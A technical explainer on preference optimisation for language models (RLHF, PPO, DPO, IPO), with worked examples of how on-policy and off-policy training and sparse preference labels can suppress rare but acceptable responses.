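# Off-policy and on-policy preference optimisation, and how training can suppress unlikely but acceptable responses

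## Preference training and where its responses come from

Preference optimisation is a stage in training language models. A judge, either a person or another AI model, compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training on many such comparisons makes the model more likely to give the kind of response that judges prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes using this method on GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. Human raters found the answers of the resulting InstructGPT models more appropriate, and the models followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably.

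In on-policy preference training, the model writes the responses that the judge compares, using its current state as training goes on. In off-policy training, the responses come from people, other models, or a much earlier version of the same model. One difference in their results is that off-policy training can lower the probability of responses that no judge marked as bad, including good ones that the model rarely gave to begin with. Sometimes it even lowers the probability of the response that the judge preferred.

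### From next tokens to whole responses

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give Meta's Llama 3 as an example: it has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and its pre-training ran over more than 15 trillion tokens of text. Pre-training consists of next-token prediction. At each position the network computes one number, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

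$$\pi(v \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Here $s$ is the text so far and $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If training raises the first logit to 3, the probabilities become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The second and third tokens each lose more than half of their probability, even though their logits did not change, because the probabilities must sum to one.

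The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so practitioners work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If each token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about seven in ten billion. Nearly every long response is therefore improbable in absolute terms, so "unlikely" only makes sense relative to other responses to the same prompt.

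A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving rewards. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the finished response as the trajectory.

A pre-trained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers first apply supervised fine-tuning. People, or sometimes a stronger model, write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the log-probability of each response token by token. Other responses lose probability only as a side effect. Developers then freeze a copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Preference training starts from this model and measures how far the policy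 has moved from it.

### Preference pairs and the goal of training

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which was preferred. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests a polite acknowledgement, an explanation and a new deadline. The rejected one advises the student to say "you were busy" and leave the professor to deal with it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons like this are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. But comparisons also carry less information, because the label doesn't show whether the rejected response was bad or only slightly worse.

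To get from rankings to numbers, nearly all of this work uses the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a reward $r(x,y)$, a hidden score for quality, and that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between zero and one. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The response with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1 and an 88% chance if the gap is 2. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so preferences can reveal only differences in reward. Zeng and colleagues trace the formula to older models of human choice, in which a person perceives each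 option's value with random noise and picks the option that looks best at that moment.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a score on a single scale, so it cannot represent a cycle of preferences. A group can produce such a cycle even if each member is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two thirds of the group then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Zeng and colleagues use a case like this to show that pooled preferences may fit no Bradley-Terry model, though most methods use one anyway.

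With rewards in hand, the goal of training takes the form of a trade-off, the KL-regularised objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}$ means the average over responses that the policy itself would produce. The first term increases with reward. The KL divergence in the second term measures the distance between the policy and the reference model, and the constant $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward estimate is accurate only for text similar to the text it was learned from, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring response.

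This objective has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over $\pi$, so they combine into one, and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log q(x,y)\big], \qquad q(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The product $q$ would be a probability distribution if it summed to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, makes it one and adds only a constant to the expression. What remains is a KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

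$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the response's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities of all responses sum to one.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The reference model gives a curt one 70% of the time, a full one 29% and an unusual but equally good one 1%. Let the curt answer have reward 0 and the other two reward 1, with $\beta = 0.5$. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the two good answers by $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and, after rescaling, yields 24%, 73.5% and 2.5%. The unusual answer more than doubles in probability and keeps its ratio of one to 29 with the full answer. In general, a response loses probability at the optimum only if its reward is below $\beta \log Z(x)$, a threshold that is the same for every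 response to that prompt, however rare (about 0.54 in this example). A practical method that lowers the unusual answer's probability has therefore departed from the solution of its own objective.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Computing the exact solution would require the reward of every possible response, and there are far too many to score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead approximates the solution by sampling responses.

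It begins with the reward model. Developers draw pairs of responses, typically from the fine-tuned model, and collect labels for them. They then take a copy of the fine-tuned model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to predict the labels. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under the Bradley-Terry model:

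$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable numbers, as $\theta$ does for the policy's. After this the reward model usually stays fixed.

Next comes a loop. The current policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each one, and the procedure subtracts $\beta\,(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, which is the KL penalty for that particular response. An update then changes the policy in the direction that raises the expected score. The simplest update, REINFORCE, is a plain policy gradient:

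$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,\bar r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make $y$ more probable, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\bar r$ is the score relative to the rest of the batch. The update makes a response more probable if it scored above average and less probable if it scored below. A update that lowers a response's probability is called a negative gradient. People tend to associate negative gradients with other methods, so Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) stress in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that this method uses them too. After the update, the policy writes new responses and the loop repeats.

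REINFORCE uses each response once and throws it away, which is expensive. Proximal policy optimisation, PPO, gets several updates out of one batch. After the first of them the responses no longer come from quite the current policy, and PPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's probability now and its probability at the time of sampling. The contribution of each token to the objective is

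$$\min\Big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big)$$

The advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much more reward followed that token than a second network, the critic, had predicted. Clipping replaces any ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20% if its advantage is positive, or fallen by 20% if its advantage is negative. As *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, this removes the incentive for large changes within one batch. The limit applies to each batch separately, so a token's probability can still change a lot over many batches.

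The critic takes up memory, and several newer methods don't use one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now common in training reasoning models, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares the reward of each with the group's average. Like methods with a critic, it samples responses from the policy, scores them and then updates the policy.

### Direct preference optimisation

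Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective but uses neither a separate reward model nor a sampling loop. Rafailov and colleagues derived it in four steps.

The starting point is the exact solution $\pi^*$ given above. Step two solves that equation for the reward. Write $h(x,y)$ for the log-ratio $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is positive if a policy gives the response more probability than the reference model does and negative if it gives less, and $h^*$ for the log-ratio of the optimal policy. Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging then gives

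$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any reward function thus corresponds to an optimal policy from which one can read the reward back, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Step three puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. That model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$, which nobody can compute, cancels:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\, h^*(x,y_c) - \beta\, h^*(x,y_r)\big)$$

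Step four replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ by the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, whose log-ratio is $h_\theta$, and fits it to the labels by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_c) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

On paper DPO and RLHF now have the same target, though only under conditions that a finite set of pairs may not meet.

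For each pair, the loss needs only four numbers, the log-probabilities of the two responses under the model being trained and under the reference model. Lambert computes the loss in four lines of code in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. Because the reference model never changes, its two log-probabilities can be computed and stored before training starts, which roughly halves peak memory.

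The gradient shows what an update does. Write $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\, h_\theta(x,y)$ for the implicit reward, the score that the policy assigns to a response by having moved toward it or away from it. Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response, that is, the directions in which the parameters must move to make each of them more probable. Then

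$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_r) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\, (g_c - g_r)\Big]$$

Training steps against this gradient, so the bracket on the right pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, with equal coefficients. The weight in front measures how wrongly the policy ranks the pair. Before the first update the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight 0.5. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, after some training, the chosen response has gained 4 in log-probability while the rejected one has lost 6. The implicit rewards are then 0.4 and −0.6, and the weight has fallen to 0.27. If the chosen response had instead lost 4 and the rejected one had gained 6, the weight would have risen to 0.73. The weight shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches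 zero. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weight and found that the language model could degenerate.

DPO spread quickly because it is simple and takes little compute, and it is still used. In *Lecture 6* of a course on the same subject, Lambert lists several open models from the second half of 2025 whose developers applied DPO or a variant: SmolLM 3, Olmo 3, LFM2 and Nemotron 3. Lambert thinks it produces a solid model but not the best one.

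### Three distinctions that often run together

A developer can choose separately between RLHF and DPO, between on-policy and off-policy responses, and between online and offline training. In practice, RLHF is usually on-policy and online, while DPO is usually off-policy and offline. People often talk as if the methods required these pairings.

On-policy training uses responses sampled from the current model, while off-policy training uses responses from any other source. Zhao and colleagues' survey separates this from the distinction between online training, where new data arrive during training, and offline training, where the whole dataset exists beforehand. For example, a developer who keeps adding fresh answers from a stronger model trains online but off-policy. In the original DPO recipe, Rafailov and colleagues have the reference model write both responses. The policy starts as a copy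 of that model, so the first update is on-policy even though the data are fixed. Each later update is a little less so because the policy has changed. In practice, as they acknowledge, people prefer to reuse public preference datasets, whose responses may come from entirely different models. In that case, they suggest first fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch.

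The remaining choice is the loss. Reward-based methods such as PPO multiply gradients by scores, while direct methods such as DPO classify pairs. The loss does not determine where the pairs come from. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider it an advantage of DPO that it does not depend on how the samples were generated.

DPO can run on-policy. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online AI feedback, in which the current model generates two responses at each training iteration, another language model picks the better one, and the pair goes into the usual DPO loss. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse a version that works in batches. The current policy generates two responses to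 each of many prompts, a judge labels them, and minimising the DPO loss on that batch gives the next policy. The old batch is then discarded. They note that such methods are, strictly speaking, only partially online, because data arrive in batches between updates.

| Method | Who writes the responses | New responses during training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | The current policy | At every update | Reward-based |
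| PPO | The policy as it stood at most a few updates ago | Every few updates | Reward-based |
| Single-round DPO | Any source: people, other models, the reference model | None | Direct |
| Iterative DPO | The policy as it stood at the start of the round | Once per round | Direct |
| Online DPO | The current policy | At every update | Direct |

The last three rows differ only in degree. Lanchantin and colleagues put them on one scale, where the copy of the model that writes responses receives the latest parameters every $s$ updates. DPO is fully online at $s = 1$ and becomes the ordinary offline method at $s = \infty$. They also tested values of 5, 10 and 100, which they call semi-online. A larger $s$ saves time because many machines can write responses in parallel without waiting for the next update. A method's name does not indicate whether the reference model changes during training. Some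 of their runs kept it fixed, while others replaced it whenever the copy that writes responses changed, so that the KL penalty measured distance from a recent policy instead of the original starting point.

Running an on-policy method on a fixed dataset is harder than running an offline method on fresh samples. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) wanted to compare online and offline training with everything else equal. They decided against PPO because it is designed for on-policy samples and it is unclear how to run it on a fixed dataset. They used IPO, a close relative of DPO with a squared loss, and changed only the distribution the responses came from.

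On-policy sampling does not by itself add new human judgement. In standard RLHF, the policy generates new responses during training, but their scores come from a reward model that developers fitted once, to a fixed set of pairs. Tajwar and colleagues therefore class on-policy RLHF as offline reinforcement learning with a learned model. Online DPO usually relies on a substitute for human judgement too. Lanchantin and colleagues used an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to score the policy's responses to everyday requests, then paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They could use a program to check answers only for mathematics problems.

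Tang and colleagues point out that in most reinforcement learning, a system that acts during training is expected to do better because it observes true rewards that a fixed data set lacks. An online advantage would be more surprising in their comparison, because the online and offline methods both got all their information about human preferences from the same pairs. The offline method trained the policy directly on those pairs, while the online method trained a preference model on them and used it to judge the policy's own responses.

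## When losing probability is a fault

Preference training cannot make some responses more probable without making others less probable. A drop in probability is a fault only if it leaves a response less probable than it should be, and preference data are poor evidence of how probable a response should be.

A model asked "How do I stop cut apples from going brown?" usually suggests lemon juice, which works. Occasionally it suggests soaking the slices in lightly salted water and rinsing them, which also works. Sometimes it suggests leaving them in the sun, which doesn't work. The salt-water answer is an unlikely acceptable response because a competent judge would accept it and the model gives it low probability compared with other responses to the same prompt.

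### Worse than another response, or unacceptable

A judge who compares lemon juice with salt water may pick lemon juice, perhaps because it is more familiar. The same judge will pick salt water over sunlight. Salt water is then rejected in one pair and chosen in the other. Whether a response is acceptable doesn't depend on the response it is paired with. The label only ranks the two, so it doesn't show whether either is acceptable.

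Collecting more preference labels doesn't show which answers are acceptable either. If 60% of judges prefer lemon juice to salt water, the Bradley-Terry model puts the two answers' rewards log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 apart, and it would put two useless answers with the same split equally far apart. Somebody has to judge answers one at a time to find the reward at which they become acceptable, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

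In some tasks a program can check whether an output is acceptable, because each output is either valid or invalid. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the ideal result of training on such rewards as a "filtered model", which produces only valid outputs and keeps the original model's ranking of them. Suppose the reference model gives lemon juice a probability of 85.5%, salt water 9.5% and sunlight 5%. Filtering out sunlight and rescaling leaves lemon juice with 90% and salt water with 10%. Preference training has a different target, because its rewards also grade the acceptable answers against each other.

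### What the objective does to a rare good answer

At the optimum of the KL-regularised objective, the ratio between the probabilities of two responses is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

The sum $Z(x)$ cancels, so other responses, such as sunlight, don't affect the ratio. Suppose the reference model gives lemon juice a probability of 0.90 and salt water 0.10, and 60% of judges prefer lemon juice. The odds of salt water start at 1 to 9. With $\beta = 1$, the exponential divides these odds by 1.5, and the probability of salt water falls to about 6.9%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it divides them by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the probability falls to about 0.2%.

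A value of 0.1 is within the usual range, which Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put at 0.01 to 0.1 in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They calculate that if 80% of people prefer one of two responses, and the reference model favours neither, the optimal policy at $\beta = 0.1$ produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time.

So a mild preference can nearly eliminate a good answer even when training works perfectly. This holds for both on-policy and off-policy methods if they share the objective. The objective doesn't penalise a response for being rare. If 60% of judges had preferred salt water, its probability at $\beta = 0.1$ would have risen from 10% to 87%, and if the judges had split evenly, it would have stayed at 10% for any $\beta$. But a response loses probability when its reward is below $\beta \log Z(x)$. This threshold rises towards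 the highest available reward as $\beta$ shrinks, so even a response that scores slightly below the best can lose probability.

With KL regularisation, equal rewards preserve the ratio between two answers' probabilities, so an answer that was rare relative to the other stays that way. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that weak regularisation and equal rewards for all correct answers tend to produce a target distribution with a single peak. Without the KL term, the objective doesn't preserve even the ratio. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that when several responses share the highest reward, moving all probability to one of them also maximises reward. Some developers train without the KL term. *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook, shows a GRPO run on the open model OLMo-2-7B with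 $\beta = 0$.

Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the maximisation of expected reward, which the KL term counteracts. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularisation prevents collapse, in the sense that any response with non-zero probability under the reference model still has non-zero probability at the optimum.

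These positions conflict less than they seem to. The KL penalty combines an entropy term, which favours spreading probability out, with a term that favours text the reference model makes likely. A single constant, $\beta$, scales both. Developers who lower $\beta$ to let the policy move away from the reference model therefore also weaken the incentive for variety, and Slocum and colleagues object to this coupling. The guarantee of non-zero probability is correct but weak, since a probability of one in a million satisfies it.

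Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, apply a stricter standard, under which the policy should give each answer in proportion to the judges' preferences. For the apples, that means 60% lemon juice and 40% salt water. By this standard the optimum is badly biased even at $\beta = 1$, and a perfect reward model would not help. Most of the bias comes from the reference model. They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference model's split within a pair was very often close to 0 or 100%, possibly because longer responses have much lower probabilities. A 90/10 split is mild by comparison. However, an answer that is equally rare before and after training has not lost probability, so "suppression" is a useful word only for a loss relative to the reference model.

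### What one label per pair does

The calculation above assumes that the training data reveal the 60/40 split, but they usually don't. Hu, He and Wipf (2024) note in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that some public datasets contain two responses per prompt and one label. The recorded preference is then 100% for whichever response that one judge picked.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one response wins every comparison with another in the data, the optimal policy gives the rejected response a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. This happens because, in the Bradley-Terry model, a response wins with certainty only if its reward is infinitely higher. A few more labels per pair help only a little. If the true preference is 80%, three independent judges will all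 pick the favourite about half the time, and the data will again show 100%.

For a single pair, the DPO loss depends only on the gap $m = h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r)$ between the two log-ratios, which starts at zero. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose that lemon juice and salt water share all the probability. With many labels split 60/40, the average loss reaches its minimum at $m \approx 4.05$, where salt water has a probability of 0.2%. With one label in favour of lemon juice, no finite gap minimises the loss. It falls from 0.51 at $m \approx 4.05$ to 0.31 at $m = 10$ and 0.007 at $m = 50$, while the probability of salt water falls to about five in a million and then to about $2 \times 10^{-23}$.

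Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) extended this to whole datasets in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. Under these assumptions, DPO training reaches its lowest possible loss exactly when the total probability of the rejected responses approaches zero and every chosen response keeps some probability, however small. The chosen responses may also end up near zero, with almost all the probability on text that appears nowhere in the data. Changing $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a policy but cannot change the endpoint.

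It is debatable how well this describes a real language model. A network shares its parameters across prompts, so what it learns from one pair carries over to similar pairs. If judges disagree about salt water across many similar prompts, their conflicting labels may partly restore the 60/40 split. Fisch and colleagues reply that their assumptions are more realistic than they seem, because datasets usually have only one or a few labels per pair, while models have billions of parameters, far more than the number of pairs.

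Hu and colleagues show that with one label per pair, DPO's minimiser does not depend on the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. In practice, trained models still resemble their reference models, mostly because developers stop training before reaching the minimum, but also because weight decay and the limits of the network restrict how far the policy moves. Once such limits matter, the proof that DPO and RLHF share a solution no longer strictly applies. How much probability a rejected response keeps can then depend as much on the number of training steps as on $\beta$.

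Four times in ten, the judge will pick salt water instead, and if that is the only label, the same loss pushes the probability of lemon juice towards zero. Azar and colleagues explain why rare answers are still more at risk. When there are many possible responses and little data, some responses appear only once or twice and may never win a comparison. DPO pushes the probability of a response that never wins towards zero, however weak the evidence against it. Azar and colleagues would prefer such a response to stay close to its reference probability, since there is so little evidence about its quality.

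RLHF starts from the same labels and in principle has the same problem, because the best-fitting reward model would also assign infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits, so its scores stay finite. The protection therefore comes from the separate reward model and its regularisation, not from on-policy sampling. If the judge in online DPO always preferred lemon juice, its labels would also show a 100% preference, however many new pairs it labelled.

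### A loss with a finite target

Azar and colleagues' remedy starts from a general objective. Training maximises the average of $\Psi(p)$ minus the usual KL penalty, where $p$ is the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to a comparison response, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to $\Psi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches one. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% increases this $\Psi$ by about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

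Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(p) = p$ instead, which cannot exceed one. The corresponding loss on preference pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_\theta(x,y_c) - h_\theta(x,y_r) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

DPO always gains from a wider gap. IPO has a target, $1/(2\beta)$, and the loss rises again if the gap overshoots it. If a fraction $p$ of many labels favours one response, IPO settles at a gap of $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$ and DPO at $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For the apples, the probability of salt water, which starts at 10%, ends up as follows:

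| $\beta$ | Labels | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many, 60% for lemon juice | 6.9% | 9.1% |
| 1 | One, for lemon juice | 0 | 6.3% |
| 0.1 | Many, 60% for lemon juice | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | One, for lemon juice | 0 | 0.07% |

IPO keeps probabilities from falling to zero, and $\beta$ again controls how far the policy moves. The drop can still be large, however. With one label and $\beta = 0.1$, salt water ends at 0.07%, below the 0.2% it would have at the RLHF optimum if the judges' true preferences were known.

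Part of the reason is that IPO sets the same target gap for every pair, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) observes. It aims for the same gap between two good answers that are nearly tied as between a good answer and a useless one. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) adds that the loss controls the ratio within a pair but not how far each response's own probability moves from the reference model. A fixed gap may also be too small to overturn a strong starting preference, which *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves in general form. If the one judge had picked salt water, IPO at $\beta = 1$ would have raised its probability only to 15%.

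The evidence that IPO protects rare responses comes from very small problems. Azar and colleagues trained policies with three possible responses for 18,000 steps. When the data compared each pair once and the ranking was consistent, DPO converged on the top response for every $\beta$ they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference policy when regularisation was strong. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) found that IPO's squared loss outperformed DPO's logistic loss on a summarisation task. They attribute this to the squared loss's constant curvature, whereas the logistic loss flattens as the gap between preferred and rejected responses grows. Their result is about the quality of the summaries, so it is only indirect evidence about rare ones.

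### Three sources of suppression

An acceptable response can lose probability for reasons that call for different remedies.

**Suppression required by the objective** occurs when judges rate a response below its competitors on average and a small $\beta$ turns that difference into a large gap in probability. The response would lose probability even with unlimited labels and a perfect optimiser. To test for this, one can collect many judgements of the same two responses, estimate the difference in reward, and calculate the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy. If the trained policy has the same ratio, training worked as specified, and only changing the objective or $\beta$ will help.

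**Suppression from finite labels** pushes the ratio past that point because training treats a handful of judgements as certainty. Its direct form affects responses that appear in the data as rejected, and it grows as training continues. The natural test is to have more judges label the same pairs, then retrain on the proportion of judges who prefer each response, with everything else unchanged. Any part of the drop in probability that disappears was due to the labels.

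**Suppression as a side effect of the updates** covers losses of probability that follow from neither the rewards nor the labels. An update on one pair also changes the probabilities of responses outside the pair. In the squeezing effect, for instance, pushing down an already unlikely response moves probability to the most likely response and away from most others. The test compares two responses, one common and one rare, that appear in no pair and that judges rate equally. At the optimum, the ratio of their probabilities would be the same as under the reference model for any $\beta$. If the rare one has become less likely relative to the common one, and any reward model used in training also scores the two equally, the updates are the likely cause.

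All three tests need the probabilities themselves, because sampling can hardly distinguish a rare answer from one that training has eliminated. If salt water has a probability of 0.2%, a hundred sampled answers will omit it about four times in five. But the log-probability of one exact text can fall while another wording of the same advice becomes more likely, so a careful test scores several wordings of each answer.

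A shift between wordings is also the simplest case of a harmless loss of variety. Someone who asks about apples once and is told to use lemon juice loses nothing if the model no longer phrases that advice in ten different ways. Losing minority answers can even help when disagreement among raters is mostly error. Slocum and colleagues trained on a dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time. Much of that disagreement was probably noise, and they note that favouring the majority then works like a vote that cancels out individual mistakes.

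Losing probability on acceptable responses matters when someone samples many answers and needs only one to be right. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. A policy that kept the 40% share would have a 99% chance of using coordinates at least once in ten attempts. If training starts from an even split, the optimal policy for $\beta = 0.1$ uses coordinates in 1.7% of attempts, which lowers that chance to 16%. The loss of probability also matters when variety is itself part of a correct answer. In another of their examples, 55% of people surveyed about the best way to reduce income inequality choose a higher minimum wage, and the rest divide among three other policies. A model that gives the majority's choice 99% of the time misrepresents what people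 think.

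## What a fixed set of pairs leaves undetermined

A fixed set of preference pairs constrains only a small part of a policy, so training can have side effects. The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. Training can therefore divide both responses' probabilities by ten without changing that loss, no matter which other responses gain the freed probability.

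### Policies with the same loss

Suppose a reference model answers the question about apples with lemon juice 60% of the time, salt water 30% and sunlight 10%. The data contain one pair, in which a judge preferred lemon juice to salt water. Apart from the reference model, all the policies in this table have the same loss:

| Policy | Lemon juice | Salt water | Sunlight | Gap | Loss at $\beta = 0.1$ | KL from reference |
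|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Lemon juice keeps its share | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 2.30 | 0.585 | 0.42 |
| Both compared answers collapse | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.937 | 2.30 | 0.585 | 1.94 |
| Smallest KL divergence | 0.834 | 0.042 | 0.125 | 2.30 | 0.585 | 0.22 |
| Only the two compared logits move | 0.907 | 0.045 | 0.048 | 2.30 | 0.585 | 0.25 |

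The loss is the same because each of these policies makes lemon juice 20 times as likely as salt water, up from twice as likely. Sunlight can have any probability between zero and one without changing the loss. When the probabilities of both compared answers collapse, the preferred answer loses nine tenths of its probability and the useless one rises to 93.7%, but the loss is still the same.

The loss permits this collapse but does not push towards it. If each answer had its own logit, gradient descent would raise the logit of lemon juice, lower that of salt water by the same amount and leave that of sunlight unchanged. This gives the last row. A language model has no separate logit for each whole response, so the outcome depends on how its parameters link responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes more generally that two policies can improve on the same preference objective while redistributing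 probability very differently.

In RLHF, the reward model also scores sunlight, so the KL-regularised objective has exactly one optimum. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 2.30 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.23 between lemon juice and salt water. If the reward model scores sunlight as high as lemon juice, the optimum is 82% lemon juice, 4% salt water and 14% sunlight. But the pair contains no information about sunlight, so its score is an extrapolation. If sunlight scored 0.45 above lemon juice, as it would if 61% of judges preferred it to lemon juice, the optimum would be the collapsed policy.

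Some of this freedom is harmless. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Zeng and colleagues note that setting the reward of one response makes the best-fitting reward function unique. With a fixed dataset, though, this determines the rewards only of responses that a chain of comparisons links to that one, and no such chain links sunlight to lemon juice.

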